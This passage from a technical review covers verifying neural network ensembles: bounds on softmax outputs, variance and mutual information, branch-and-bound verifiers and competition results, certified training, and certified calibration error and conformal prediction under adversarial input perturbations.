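One of their small examples shows how a penalty helps, although its published result is wrong. The example bounds the average of $e^{-X}$ from above, where $X$ is a random value between 0 and 1. Using only these limits gives a bound of 1. A linear penalty also uses the average of $X$, which is 0.54 for their distribution, and lowers the bound to 0.66, close to the true value of 0.61. They report 0.37, but $e^{-X}$ is never below 0.37 on this interval, so its average could be that low only if $X$ were always 1. The error comes from using the mean of a normal distribution before its tails are cut off. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example.

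For the final layer, Berrada and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of softmax outputs minus a linear penalty, without relaxing the softmax. The work grows as $3^K$ for $K$ classes, or 59,049 for ten, and can all run in parallel. They used this method to bound the highest class probability on unfamiliar images. The table shows how well a threshold on that probability separates familiar from unfamiliar images, measured as the area under the curve (AUC), where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is guessing.

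| Network | Largest change | Guaranteed, older bounds | Guaranteed, new method | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, digits | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, digits | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Dropout, digits | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The improvement over the older bounds is large, and none of these networks was trained in a way that makes verification easier. But only two of the nine settings have a guarantee above 50%, and a guarantee below 50% doesn't prove that the detector beats guessing.

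The framework doesn't fit a deep ensemble directly, because it assumes the random weights in different layers are independent. In an ensemble, choosing member 3's first layer also determines its second layer. One could instead treat all the members as one wide deterministic network and average the softmax outputs at the end. According to Wei and colleagues, the framework covers proper scores, but Berrada and colleagues give no explicit formulation or algorithm for them.

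Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, divide part of the weight space into boxes $J_i$ that do not overlap. For each box, they find the lowest probability of class $c$ over all permitted inputs and all weights in the box, then average:

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \bar p_c(x) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(J_i) \min_{x \in \mathcal{X},\; w \in J_i} p_c(x, w)$$

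The formula assigns the class zero probability for weights outside the boxes. For a finite ensemble of $M$ members, each box shrinks to a single member's weights, with probability $1/M$, and the formula reduces to analyzing each member separately.

An upper bound of the same kind can certify uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues call an image robustly uncertain if the averaged probability of every class provably stays below 0.8 throughout the ball. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and gave it handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For very small changes to these images, they could certify uncertainty on many more of the digits than the clothing pictures. At 224 by 224 pixels, they obtained no useful certificates of uncertainty. Their certificates that predictions resist attack were still informative at 128 by 128 pixels, though these networks had been trained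 for robustness.

In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) instead average at every layer. They work backwards from the output and bound the expected result as a function of each layer's values, so they never have to combine the worst possible weights from all layers. They also criticise the experiments by Berrada and colleagues for cutting off each weight's normal distribution at three standard deviations. All of a network's thousands of weights must lie within these limits, so with two hidden layers of 48 units, the remaining region contains only 0.1% of the joint distribution.

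On a robot-arm regression task with two hidden layers of 128 units, BNN-DP bounded the average prediction to a range of 0.24. The method of Berrada and colleagues gave a range of 421, even though it covered only the truncated distribution. The advantage was smaller for classification. On digits with one hidden layer of 64 units, BNN-DP certified a radius of 0.015 and the older method 0.010, and for convolutional networks the older method certified slightly larger radii. Adams and colleagues note that for a finite ensemble their method reduces to bounding a weighted sum of ordinary networks and propagating the bounds backwards. This would keep the input shared across the networks, but their experiments use normal distributions over the weights.

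### Certifying variance and mutual information

The certificates for Bayesian networks limit the confidence of the averaged prediction but don't bound how much the members disagree. If no class has an averaged probability above 0.8, the entropy of the mean is at least 0.50, whether the members are all unsure or contradict one another. A limited search in October 2026 found no published certificate for the variance or mutual information of an ensemble's probabilities, though one may exist. Amir and colleagues computed ensemble variance only on sampled inputs.

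The mathematics doesn't rule such certificates out. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, as *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* writes it. The first part is convex, but chords can replace its squares just as they do for the Brier score. If member $m$ gives class $k$ a probability between $l_{mk}$ and $u_{mk}$, then

$$\text{Variance} \;\le\; \sum_k \Bigl( \frac{1}{M} \sum_m \bigl[(l_{mk} + u_{mk})\,p^{(m)}_k - l_{mk} u_{mk}\bigr] - \bar p_k^{\,2} \Bigr)$$

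The chords are linear and $-\bar p_k^{\,2}$ is concave, so this is another concave maximisation. It would need both upper and lower softmax bounds for every class, because maximising the objective can raise or lower a probability.

The same step works for mutual information, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* describes as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. The entropy of the mean prediction is already concave. Subtracting the members' entropies adds terms of the form $p \ln p$, which are convex and so lie below their chords.

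These bounds are valid but can be very loose when the probabilities have wide ranges. In the running example, the true maximum variance is 0.0049, but the chord formula's maximum is at least 0.058, its value at $x = 0.4$, where the members agree and the variance is zero. Bounding the difference between the members gives a tighter result here. The joint bound of 0.7 on the logit difference limits the probability difference to 0.7/4 = 0.175, and the variance to half its square, 0.015. For small balls the chords may be adequate, since a range of 0.02 gives an error of at most 0.0001 in each squared term.

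One could also try to bound mutual information using variance. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes total variance as a convenient way to get an upper bound, but warns that the two measures diverge unless each model's predictive distribution is close to normal with roughly constant variance. For class probabilities, one guaranteed upper bound on mutual information is the sum of each class's variance divided by its averaged probability. This bound can become far too large when the proof can't rule out an averaged probability near zero for some class.

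## Branch and bound, current verifiers and the cost of scale

A convex relaxation gives a single certified bound for the whole input set. When that bound is too loose, the usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the set into parts and bounds each part separately. Mixed-integer solvers and MarabouOpt use this method. Today's fastest verifiers do too, but they get their bounds mainly from bound propagation instead of linear programs.

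To maximise an objective, the method goes through these steps:

1. Attack the whole input set and store the best value found.
2. Compute a certified bound for the current region.
3. Discard the region if its bound is no higher than the best attack value, because nothing in it can win.
4. Otherwise split the region in two, either by fixing an unstable ReLU as active or inactive, or by halving the range of one input.
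5. Attack and bound both parts, then continue with the open region that has the highest bound.

At any moment, even when time runs out, the true maximum is at most the larger of the best attack value and the highest bound among the open regions.

In the running example, the joint relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.7 on $\lvert f_1 - f_2 \rvert$, and an attack that reaches $x = 1$ finds a value of 0.6. Splitting at $x = 0$ makes the first member's ReLU linear on each side.

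| Region | Bound on $f_1 - f_2$ | Bound on $f_2 - f_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| x from −1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither half can exceed 0.6, so 0.6 is the true maximum.

The second member's ReLU is still unstable in the left half, but the upper end of its input range drops from 1.4 to 0.4, while the lower end stays at −0.6. The triangle's upper edge becomes $h_2 \le 0.4(x + 1)$. A solver that kept the old range would still allow $h_2 = 0.7$ at $x = 0$ and gain nothing from the split. Recomputing the range matters more for ensembles than for single networks. Within one network, a split affects the layers after the split unit, and a solver might update only those. The other members' units don't come after it, so the split affects them only through the shared input.

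Bound propagation has a further difficulty. It maximises a linear function over the original ball and ignores the condition $x \le 0$. At $x = 1$, the function $0.4(x+1)$ reaches 0.8. β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, adds the split condition with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$:

$$f_2 - f_1 \;\le\; 0.4\,(x + 1) - \beta x$$

The extra term is never negative for $x \le 0$, so the bound remains valid there. With $\beta = 0.4$, the bound equals 0.4 for every $x$. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) explain in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that optimising such multipliers is equivalent to solving the linear program with the split constraints, but runs much faster on a graphics processor (GPU).

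### Splitting the softmax

Once every ReLU is fixed, the softmax is the only remaining nonlinearity, so a solver must also split the ranges of the logits to tighten the bounds on probabilities further. α,β-CROWN has a component for this, GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions.

When the logit difference between two classes ranges from −2 to 2, the true probability at the midpoint is 0.5 and the LSE lower bound is 0.324, an error of 0.176. After a split at zero, the errors at the midpoints of the two halves are 0.067 and 0.025. For narrow ranges, halving the width cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number of splits removes it everywhere. A certified bound on the NLL may therefore approach the true maximum without reaching it, so the solver needs a tolerance at which to stop. With five members and ten classes, the solver also has 45 logit differences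 to choose from at each step.

### NP-hardness and the number of cases

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Strong and colleagues note, citing the *Reluplex* paper. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the VNN-COMP 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues illustrates why by turning logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer, where each input represents a variable that is true (1) or false (0).

Such a network needs one ReLU per clause of the puzzle. For the clause "a or b or not c", $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. All these penalties can be zero on the same input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do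 that.

An ensemble with a shared input is one wide network, so the hardness result also applies to it. Five members with 30 unstable ReLUs each have at most $2^{150}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{45}$, activation patterns. But NP-hardness only concerns the worst case, and four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which have up to 100 variables. A solver can also eliminate up to $2^{140}$ patterns at once by closing a region after ten ReLU splits.

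Many patterns never occur, like one of the four in the running example. $N$ first-layer ReLUs divide an $n$-dimensional input space into at most $\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N}{k}$ regions. For 150 ReLUs, the limit is 11,326 regions with two inputs and about 612 million with five. It reaches $2^{150}$ only with 150 or more inputs, but even a small greyscale image has 784.

### Why a relaxation needs splitting

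A tighter relaxation of each ReLU can't replace splitting, because the triangle is already the smallest convex set for one ReLU with a given input range. A method that treats each ReLU separately therefore can't improve on the linear program built from all the triangles. In the running example, the point $x = 0$, $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 0.7$ satisfies every triangle constraint, so any method that uses only those constraints must return at least 0.7 for $f_2 - f_1$, whatever slopes it picks and however long it runs. Narrower ranges for the individual units would help, but here the ranges are already exact.

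To get below 0.7, a method has to use more information. One option is to add cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several units and exclude impossible combinations. α,β-CROWN generates them in addition to splitting. The smallest convex set containing all the real input-output pairs would give the exact maximum of any linear objective, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

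The competition gives a rough measure of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool, runs a gradient attack and then bound propagation with optimised slopes, without any splitting.

| Results on 3,373 instances | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Properties proved | 544 | 1,982 |

The simple attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but the simple proof method produced only 27% as many proofs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that basic bound propagation can prove, and because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. On a malware-classification benchmark without such a filter, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

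### What makes a query expensive

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from the 2026 competition.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator joined to a distance predictor | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
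| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network was among those solved completely, and one of the smallest had the lowest success rate. The benchmark proposers chose the difficulty, so these percentages don't estimate how often verification succeeds on ordinary inputs. For the 100-class and transformer benchmarks, they left out images that basic bound propagation could verify and allowed 100 seconds per instance.

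The time for one pass of bound propagation grows in proportion to the number of ensemble members, but the number of cases grows exponentially. If five members have 30 unstable ReLUs each, analysing them separately involves at most $5 \times 2^{30}$ activation patterns (about 5.4 billion), while analysing them jointly involves up to $2^{150}$. Accordingly, Amir and colleagues' queries about all five members timed out far more often than those about pairs.

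**Unstable units.** The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this cause by taking a network and a property and building an equivalent network with more unstable ReLUs. For example, if a unit's value $v$ is always positive, the network can compute it as $c + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - v)$. If the constant $c$ is inside the range of $v$, both new units are unstable. When $v - c$ ranges from −1 to 1, the triangles allow an error of 0.5 at $v = c$, where the original unit had none. On a mix of original and altered networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, while a tool called Bright solved 68% and SuperSimple solved 43%.

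**Input dimension.** Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs and about $10^{236}$ for 784, so input splitting is practical only when few inputs vary. It is attractive for ensembles with few inputs because splitting an input narrows the ranges in every member at once, while a ReLU split fixes one unit of one member. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every instance within a limit of about two minutes.

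The image generator in the table has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. An ensemble of image classifiers could also benefit from having few inputs if a generator describes the permitted images.

A larger radius ε makes more ReLUs unstable. Wei and colleagues did not split, so splitting could have closed part of the gap that opened as they increased the radius, though it would have created more regions.

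**Nonlinear outputs.** The softmax inside attention layers probably contributes to the low success rate on transformers, although the filtering makes it hard to say how much. An ensemble of classifiers is simpler in this respect because it applies softmax only at the end. The competition entry ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but I would treat that with caution because it solved only a quarter of the 100-class instances. A false proof would also be hard to expose, because the proposers had removed nearly all transformer instances with known counterexamples.

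### Choosing a tool for an ensemble

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

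None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is an ensemble whose members share an input and whose outputs are averaged or compared. The closest may be isomorphic ACAS Xu, for which they had not yet received a description. Its name and file format suggest that its 50 instances compare collision-avoidance networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. These results are encouraging for small networks with few inputs, but they don't test averaging or a softmax.

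Marabou did not take part in 2026, so there is no recent comparison on equal hardware. The three kinds of tool differ in what they offer an ensemble:

| Requirement | Marabou | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several members on one input | Shared input variables | One merged network | Shared input variables |
| Softmax | Unsupported when Kovács and colleagues used it | Bounds, with splitting | Only through bounds or approximations |
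| "Class 1 or class 2 wins" | Disjunctions | Disjunctions | Binary variables |
| A maximum instead of yes or no | MarabouOpt, for linear objectives | Repeated queries | Direct |

For averaged probabilities, α,β-CROWN looks like the best starting point. It accepts general computation graphs, so a user can build one network that sends the input to all five members, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. Propagating bounds backwards from the average gives a single linear function of the shared input, which preserves cancellations between members. Comparing two members still requires splitting to remove the accumulated approximation errors that Teuber and colleagues warn about. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its tight ranges to a mixed-integer solver.

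Marabou and mixed-integer solvers are still reasonable choices for questions about logits and votes on small ensembles, although Marabou ran out of memory on Kovács and colleagues' convolutional ensembles. Strong and colleagues suggest approximating a nonlinear objective such as $y^2$ with extra ReLU layers. The result is exact only for the approximation, so a certified bound on the original objective has to include the largest approximation error.

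Until recently, a competition tool could take several networks only if they were merged into one, because the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies of a network, and that the merged file differs from the files people deploy. The lost sharing matters less for deep ensembles, whose members have different weights. The second objection applies fully, because an error in merging could mean that a correct proof doesn't apply to the deployed system.

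VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and relate their inputs and outputs. A query about a five-member ensemble can declare each member, require their inputs to be equal and constrain the sum of their outputs. The language has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no exponential, so each network file has to contain its own softmax. To test whether the NLL can reach 1, a user would ask whether the five probabilities of the correct class can sum to 1.84 or less, since $5e^{-1}$ is just below 1.84. If the answer is UNSAT, the NLL stays below 1 throughout the input set. The language has no command for maximising, so finding the maximum NLL again takes bisection.

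Tool support is still uneven. In 2026, most tools could read most queries in the new format and fell back to the old version for queries with unknown constructs.

### Training for verifiability

Instead of improving the solver, one can train networks that are easier to verify. For any training example, the worst loss in the ball lies between two quantities that a computer can calculate:

$$\text{loss at an attacked input} \;\le\; \text{worst loss in the ball} \;\le\; \text{loss from certified bounds}$$

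Adversarial training lowers the left side, and certified training lowers the right side. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that networks trained purely on certified bounds are easy to verify but usually less accurate than adversarially trained networks, which are hard to verify. The best current methods therefore combine the two kinds of training.

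The certified part of the training loss is usually computed from the lower bounds that interval arithmetic gives on the correct class's margins. Training with tighter relaxations gives worse results, which earlier work attributes to a loss that is less smooth and harder to minimise.

Melis and colleagues combine the interval loss with a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already had adversarial training. Their objective is

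$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\text{teacher on the clean input} \,\|\, \text{student on the attacked input}\bigr) + \alpha\,(\text{interval loss})$$

where α sets the balance. The student learns to give the teacher's clean answer even under attack. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised the share of test images with a proof by up to 5.4 percentage points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features.

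Even networks trained this way can be expensive to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a mixed objective and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Radius | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
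| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for robustness at the larger radius lowers accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Timeouts are rarer at that radius, presumably because the training has to reduce each network's sensitivity more. At the smaller radius, the wide network has fewer images proved robust than the narrower one, but more than twice as many timeouts. Its share of robust images could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network, so the wide network may well be more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 tasks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which amounts to about 35 days of computing.

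Nobody in this literature seems to have tested what certified training does to an ensemble's disagreement. If each member gives nearly constant answers throughout a ball, a bound on disagreement becomes easier to prove, but the members are also less able to disagree when they should. Using one teacher for all members could make this worse, since they might learn the same mistakes from it. A proof about the retrained members also does not apply to the original ensemble.

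### Replacing proved ranges with sampled ones

Marzari and colleagues instead relax the guarantee. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs random inputs from the ball through the network, records the lowest and highest value at each hidden unit, and uses these sampled ranges to build the linear bounds. The rest works as in ordinary bound propagation.

Their small example network shows how much the ranges matter. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each and one output, whose true minimum over the input set is −33. Interval arithmetic alone gives a lower bound of −56. Linear bounds give −42 when built on the interval ranges and −34.6 when built on the exact ranges. The interval range for one hidden unit extends to 28, although the unit never exceeds 22.

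However, sampled ranges can be too narrow. If no sample took that unit above 20, the formula would give a lower bound of −31.7, which is wrong because the output can reach −33.

The number of samples follows from a classical result on tolerance limits. Suppose more than 1% of the ball gives a unit a value above the highest one sampled. Each sample had a less than 99% chance of missing that part, so the probability that all $n$ samples miss it is below $0.99^n$, which is under 1% for 459 samples. But the result limits only the share of inputs outside the sampled range. In the example, inputs that take the unit above 20 make up 0.57% of the set, and 459 random samples miss them all about 7% of the time.

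The tolerance result also doesn't limit how far the missed values lie outside the range. Marzari and colleagues therefore also bound the size of the error, using extreme value theory, which estimates the tails of a distribution from its largest observed values. With at least 99% confidence, they certify radii up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods do, and up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as two earlier probabilistic methods. They also obtain answers for competition instances that exact verifiers left undecided. Their guarantee is weaker than a worst-case one, so the comparison doesn't mean that the worst-case radii were 3.62 times too small.

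An ensemble has more ranges than a single network, and all of them must be right. With 1,500 hidden units across five members, keeping the sum of the failure probabilities below 1% means allowing each range at most a 0.0007% chance of failure. By the tolerance formula, this takes only about 2.6 times as many samples as a single range with a 1% chance of failure, because the number of samples grows logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. All members can use the same random inputs.

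Marzari and colleagues defend such guarantees by arguing that exact verifiers count a single bad input as much as a large unsafe region. A small unsafe region may be acceptable for an ensemble that receives random sensor noise. An attacker, however, chooses the input, and a search like the ones used against uncertainty estimates can target a region that random sampling would almost never hit.

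## Bounding miscalibration over a test set

The bounds so far apply to one input at a time, and averaging them gave a bound for a whole test set. This doesn't work for calibration, which can only be measured over many predictions. A single prediction with confidence 0.75 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether 0.75 was the right confidence. With many predictions of similar confidence, we can compare that confidence with the fraction that were correct.

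The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If $z_n$ is the confidence in the predicted class and $c_n$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, this amounts to

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b} \Bigl\lvert \sum_{n \in b} (c_n - z_n) \Bigr\rvert$$

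A mean proper score has one term per input, so its worst case is the average of the worst cases for each input. In the ECE, errors within a bin can cancel, so the most harmful change to one input depends on the changes to the other inputs in its bin.

### Four predictions

Suppose a classifier makes four predictions with confidence 0.75 and three are right. Its calibration error, computed with bins of width 0.1, is zero. An attacker may move each confidence by up to 0.1 but can't change any predicted label.

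| Attack | Three right | One wrong | ECE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Raise all four | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.1975 |
| Lower the right, raise the wrong | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.2725 |

In the last row, one bin contains only the correct predictions, with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.65. Another contains the incorrect prediction, with accuracy 0 and confidence 0.85. The weighted gaps are 0.75 × 0.35 and 0.25 × 0.85, which add up to 0.475.

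No attack within these limits does worse, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \lvert c_n - z_n \rvert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_n (c_n - z_n)^2}$$

The first inequality becomes an equality when no bin contains both right and wrong predictions, as in the last row.

If each confidence can move by only 0.04, the attack that most increases the squared error is no longer the one that does most harm to calibration. All four confidences then stay in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. Lowering confidence in the correct predictions and raising it in the wrong one increases the squared error most but gives an ECE of 0.02, while raising all four gives 0.04.

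The position of the bins matters too. If a bin edge is at exactly 0.75, moving the three correct predictions slightly below it raises the ECE from 0 to 0.375. A worst-case ECE therefore has to be reported with its bins, and it makes sense to report a squared error beside it.

### Attacks that leave every label alone

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) first showed that such attacks work on real networks. They extended Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on confidence to four versions, which raise or lower confidence in either the true or the predicted class. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, the strongest version raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any prediction. This version lowers confidence in right predictions and raises it in wrong ones, as in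 the last row of the table. A version that doesn't need the true labels raised the error to 25.2%.

Adversarial training limited the increase in error on ImageNet, where attacks raised it from 9.0% to 13.5%. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network had an error of 20.7% before any attack, which was higher than the ordinary network's 18.8% under the strongest attack.

### From confidence intervals to a certified score

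To get upper bounds, Emde and colleagues need two certificates for each input: the predicted label stays the same throughout the ball, and the confidence stays between $l_n$ and $u_n$. They obtain both from Gaussian smoothing, which replaces a network with the average of its outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This average can't change abruptly. With noise of standard deviation σ and an l2 radius R, a confidence $z$ can only move to a value $z'$ in the range

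$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z) - R/\sigma\bigr) \;\le\; z' \;\le\; \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z) + R/\sigma\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $z = 0.75$, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.88. Emde and colleagues also use a tighter version that takes the whole distribution of confidences over the noisy copies into account.

Their Brier score is the mean squared error of the top confidence, a simpler quantity than the score over all classes in earlier sections. Because the labels can't change, its maximum over the intervals has a closed form:

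$$\frac{1}{N} \Bigl[ \sum_{\text{right}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2 \Bigr]$$

For the four predictions, this gives the 0.2725 in the table.

### The calibration error as a mixed-integer program

For the ECE, the solver also has to decide which bin each prediction ends up in. Emde and colleagues use a binary variable $a_{n,b}$ that equals 1 if prediction $n$ is in bin $b$, and require exactly one bin per prediction. Each prediction also gets a separate confidence $z_{n,b}$ for every bin, which must lie both in the certified interval and within the bin's edges. If the two ranges don't overlap, $a_{n,b}$ must be zero. For example, with three bins of equal width, a prediction with the interval from 0.1 to 0.6 can be in the first or second bin but not the third. The solver then maximises

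$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_b \Bigl\lvert \sum_n a_{n,b}\,(c_n - z_{n,b}) \Bigr\rvert$$

They solve this approximately with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which updates one group of variables at a time and penalises violated constraints increasingly heavily. It took less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins on one graphics card. The values it found were up to 0.2 higher than those from gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the ECE. But the starting values of the bin variables strongly affected the result, and the method gives no proof that it has found the maximum.

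The approximation seems avoidable when the bins are fixed. As with a sum of absolute differences, one can solve a separate problem for every combination of signs, with one sign per bin. Within each problem, one can choose the most harmful bin and confidence for each prediction independently. The largest result across all combinations is the exact maximum over the intervals. With 15 bins there are 32,768 combinations, so 7,000 predictions take about 3.4 billion elementary steps, which is not much for a modern computer. This method doesn't work for bins whose edges move to keep their counts equal.

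### Which numbers are guarantees

| Quantity | Status |
|---|---|
| Label and confidence interval for one image | Guarantee for the smoothed network, with 99.9% confidence because it rests on random samples |
| Certified Brier score | Guarantee, if the intervals are valid |
| ECE found by ADMM | Estimate that may be too low or too high |
| Square root of the certified Brier score | Guaranteed upper limit on the ECE, if the intervals are valid |

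The ADMM value can be too low because the solver may stop below the maximum over the intervals, or too high because the intervals may include confidences that no permitted input produces.

The published Brier scores can be used to check how large the error could be. The next table covers one CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, and its last column gives the result of applying the square-root inequality to those scores.

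| l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Certified Brier score | ECE found by ADMM | Guaranteed limit on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.1% | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.413 |
| 0.20 | 59.1% | 0.186 | 0.303 | 0.431 |
| 0.50 | 49.4% | 0.209 | 0.336 | 0.458 |
| 1.00 | 32.6% | 0.287 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

At radius 1.00, a change of about 4.6 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly, the ADMM result is at most 0.025 below the maximum over the intervals. At radius 0.05, it could be far below. Emde and colleagues noticed that at large radii the confidences that maximise the Brier score also gave about the highest ECE, and conjectured that the two worst cases converge. The inequality explains why, since wide intervals let the attacker put right and wrong predictions in separate bins, which makes the two worst cases coincide.

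All these figures leave out predictions whose label the method can't certify at the given radius, but an attacker would target those too. If the method certifies a share $r$ of the predictions and the ECE of those predictions is at most $B$, the ECE over all predictions is at most $rB + (1 - r)$. With $r = 0.6$ and $B = 0.3$, this bound is 0.58.

Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on inputs chosen to harm calibration. Among the CIFAR-10 networks with nearly the highest certified accuracy at radius 1.00, the lowest ADMM estimate fell from 56.4% to 47.1%. Continuing ordinary adversarial training for the same time lowered it to 51.7%, so about half of the improvement came from extra training. At radius 0.05 the improvement was under one percentage point, and on ImageNet the effect was small at every radius.

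### What changes for an ensemble

The calibration step needs only labels and intervals bounding the confidence, so it works the same way for an ensemble as for a single network. An ensemble's confidence is its highest averaged class probability, and a verifier has to show that the same class has the highest average throughout the ball. Convex relaxations of the softmax can provide both the confidence bounds and the proof that the top class doesn't change.

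Joint analysis may matter more here than it did for proper scores, because it can determine whether a prediction counts as certified. In the toy ensemble of A and B, the members fail on opposite sides of zero. When $x$ varies by 0.9 around zero, separate analysis allows the averaged probability of the correct class to fall to 0.31, so it can't certify the label. Joint analysis gives both members the same input, which keeps the average at or above 0.52 and certifies the label.

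Smoothing also works on an ensemble if it is treated as one large network. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, so a five-member ensemble would need 500,000 network evaluations per image. The certificate would hold for the smoothed ensemble, not the original.

Using existing bounds takes less computation. For any prediction, right or wrong, the squared error of the top confidence is at most the Brier score over all classes. The square root of a certified mean Brier score is therefore a certified limit on the ECE, even if the attack changes the predicted labels. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives a closely related result, that the Brier score is an upper bound on the squared calibration error it induces. Wei and colleagues proved a mean Brier score of at most 0.0135 for their large digit ensemble when every pixel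 may change by four levels. The ECE over those 100 images is then at most 0.116, whatever the bins. For their CIFAR-10 ensemble at three levels, the same calculation gives a limit above 1, which is useless.

### From the test set to new inputs

A certified ECE applies only to the test images used to compute it. The calibration error on future inputs is much harder to estimate precisely, even without an attacker. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that a certified estimate to within about 0.02 took roughly ten million samples, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

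Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to account for both sampling error and attacks in medical imaging. Their bound for each bin is the sum of the measured calibration error, an allowance for sampling error, and the attack radius times the steepest slope of the confidence among the bin's images. They measure the slope only at the unaltered image, and it may be steeper elsewhere within the radius. The allowance for sampling error also has to cover any loss of accuracy under attack, but that loss isn't sampling error if the attack changes labels. For their vision transformers at a radius of 0.1, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins on familiar data and in fewer on data from a different distribution. The bound is better read as an estimate than as a proof, despite the word "certified".

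### Prediction sets that survive an attack

Conformal prediction avoids the bins altogether. Instead of a confidence, the system returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called the coverage. The ordinary method has three steps:

1. For each of $n$ held-out calibration images, compute a score that is high when the model does badly, such as $1 - p_y$.
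2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
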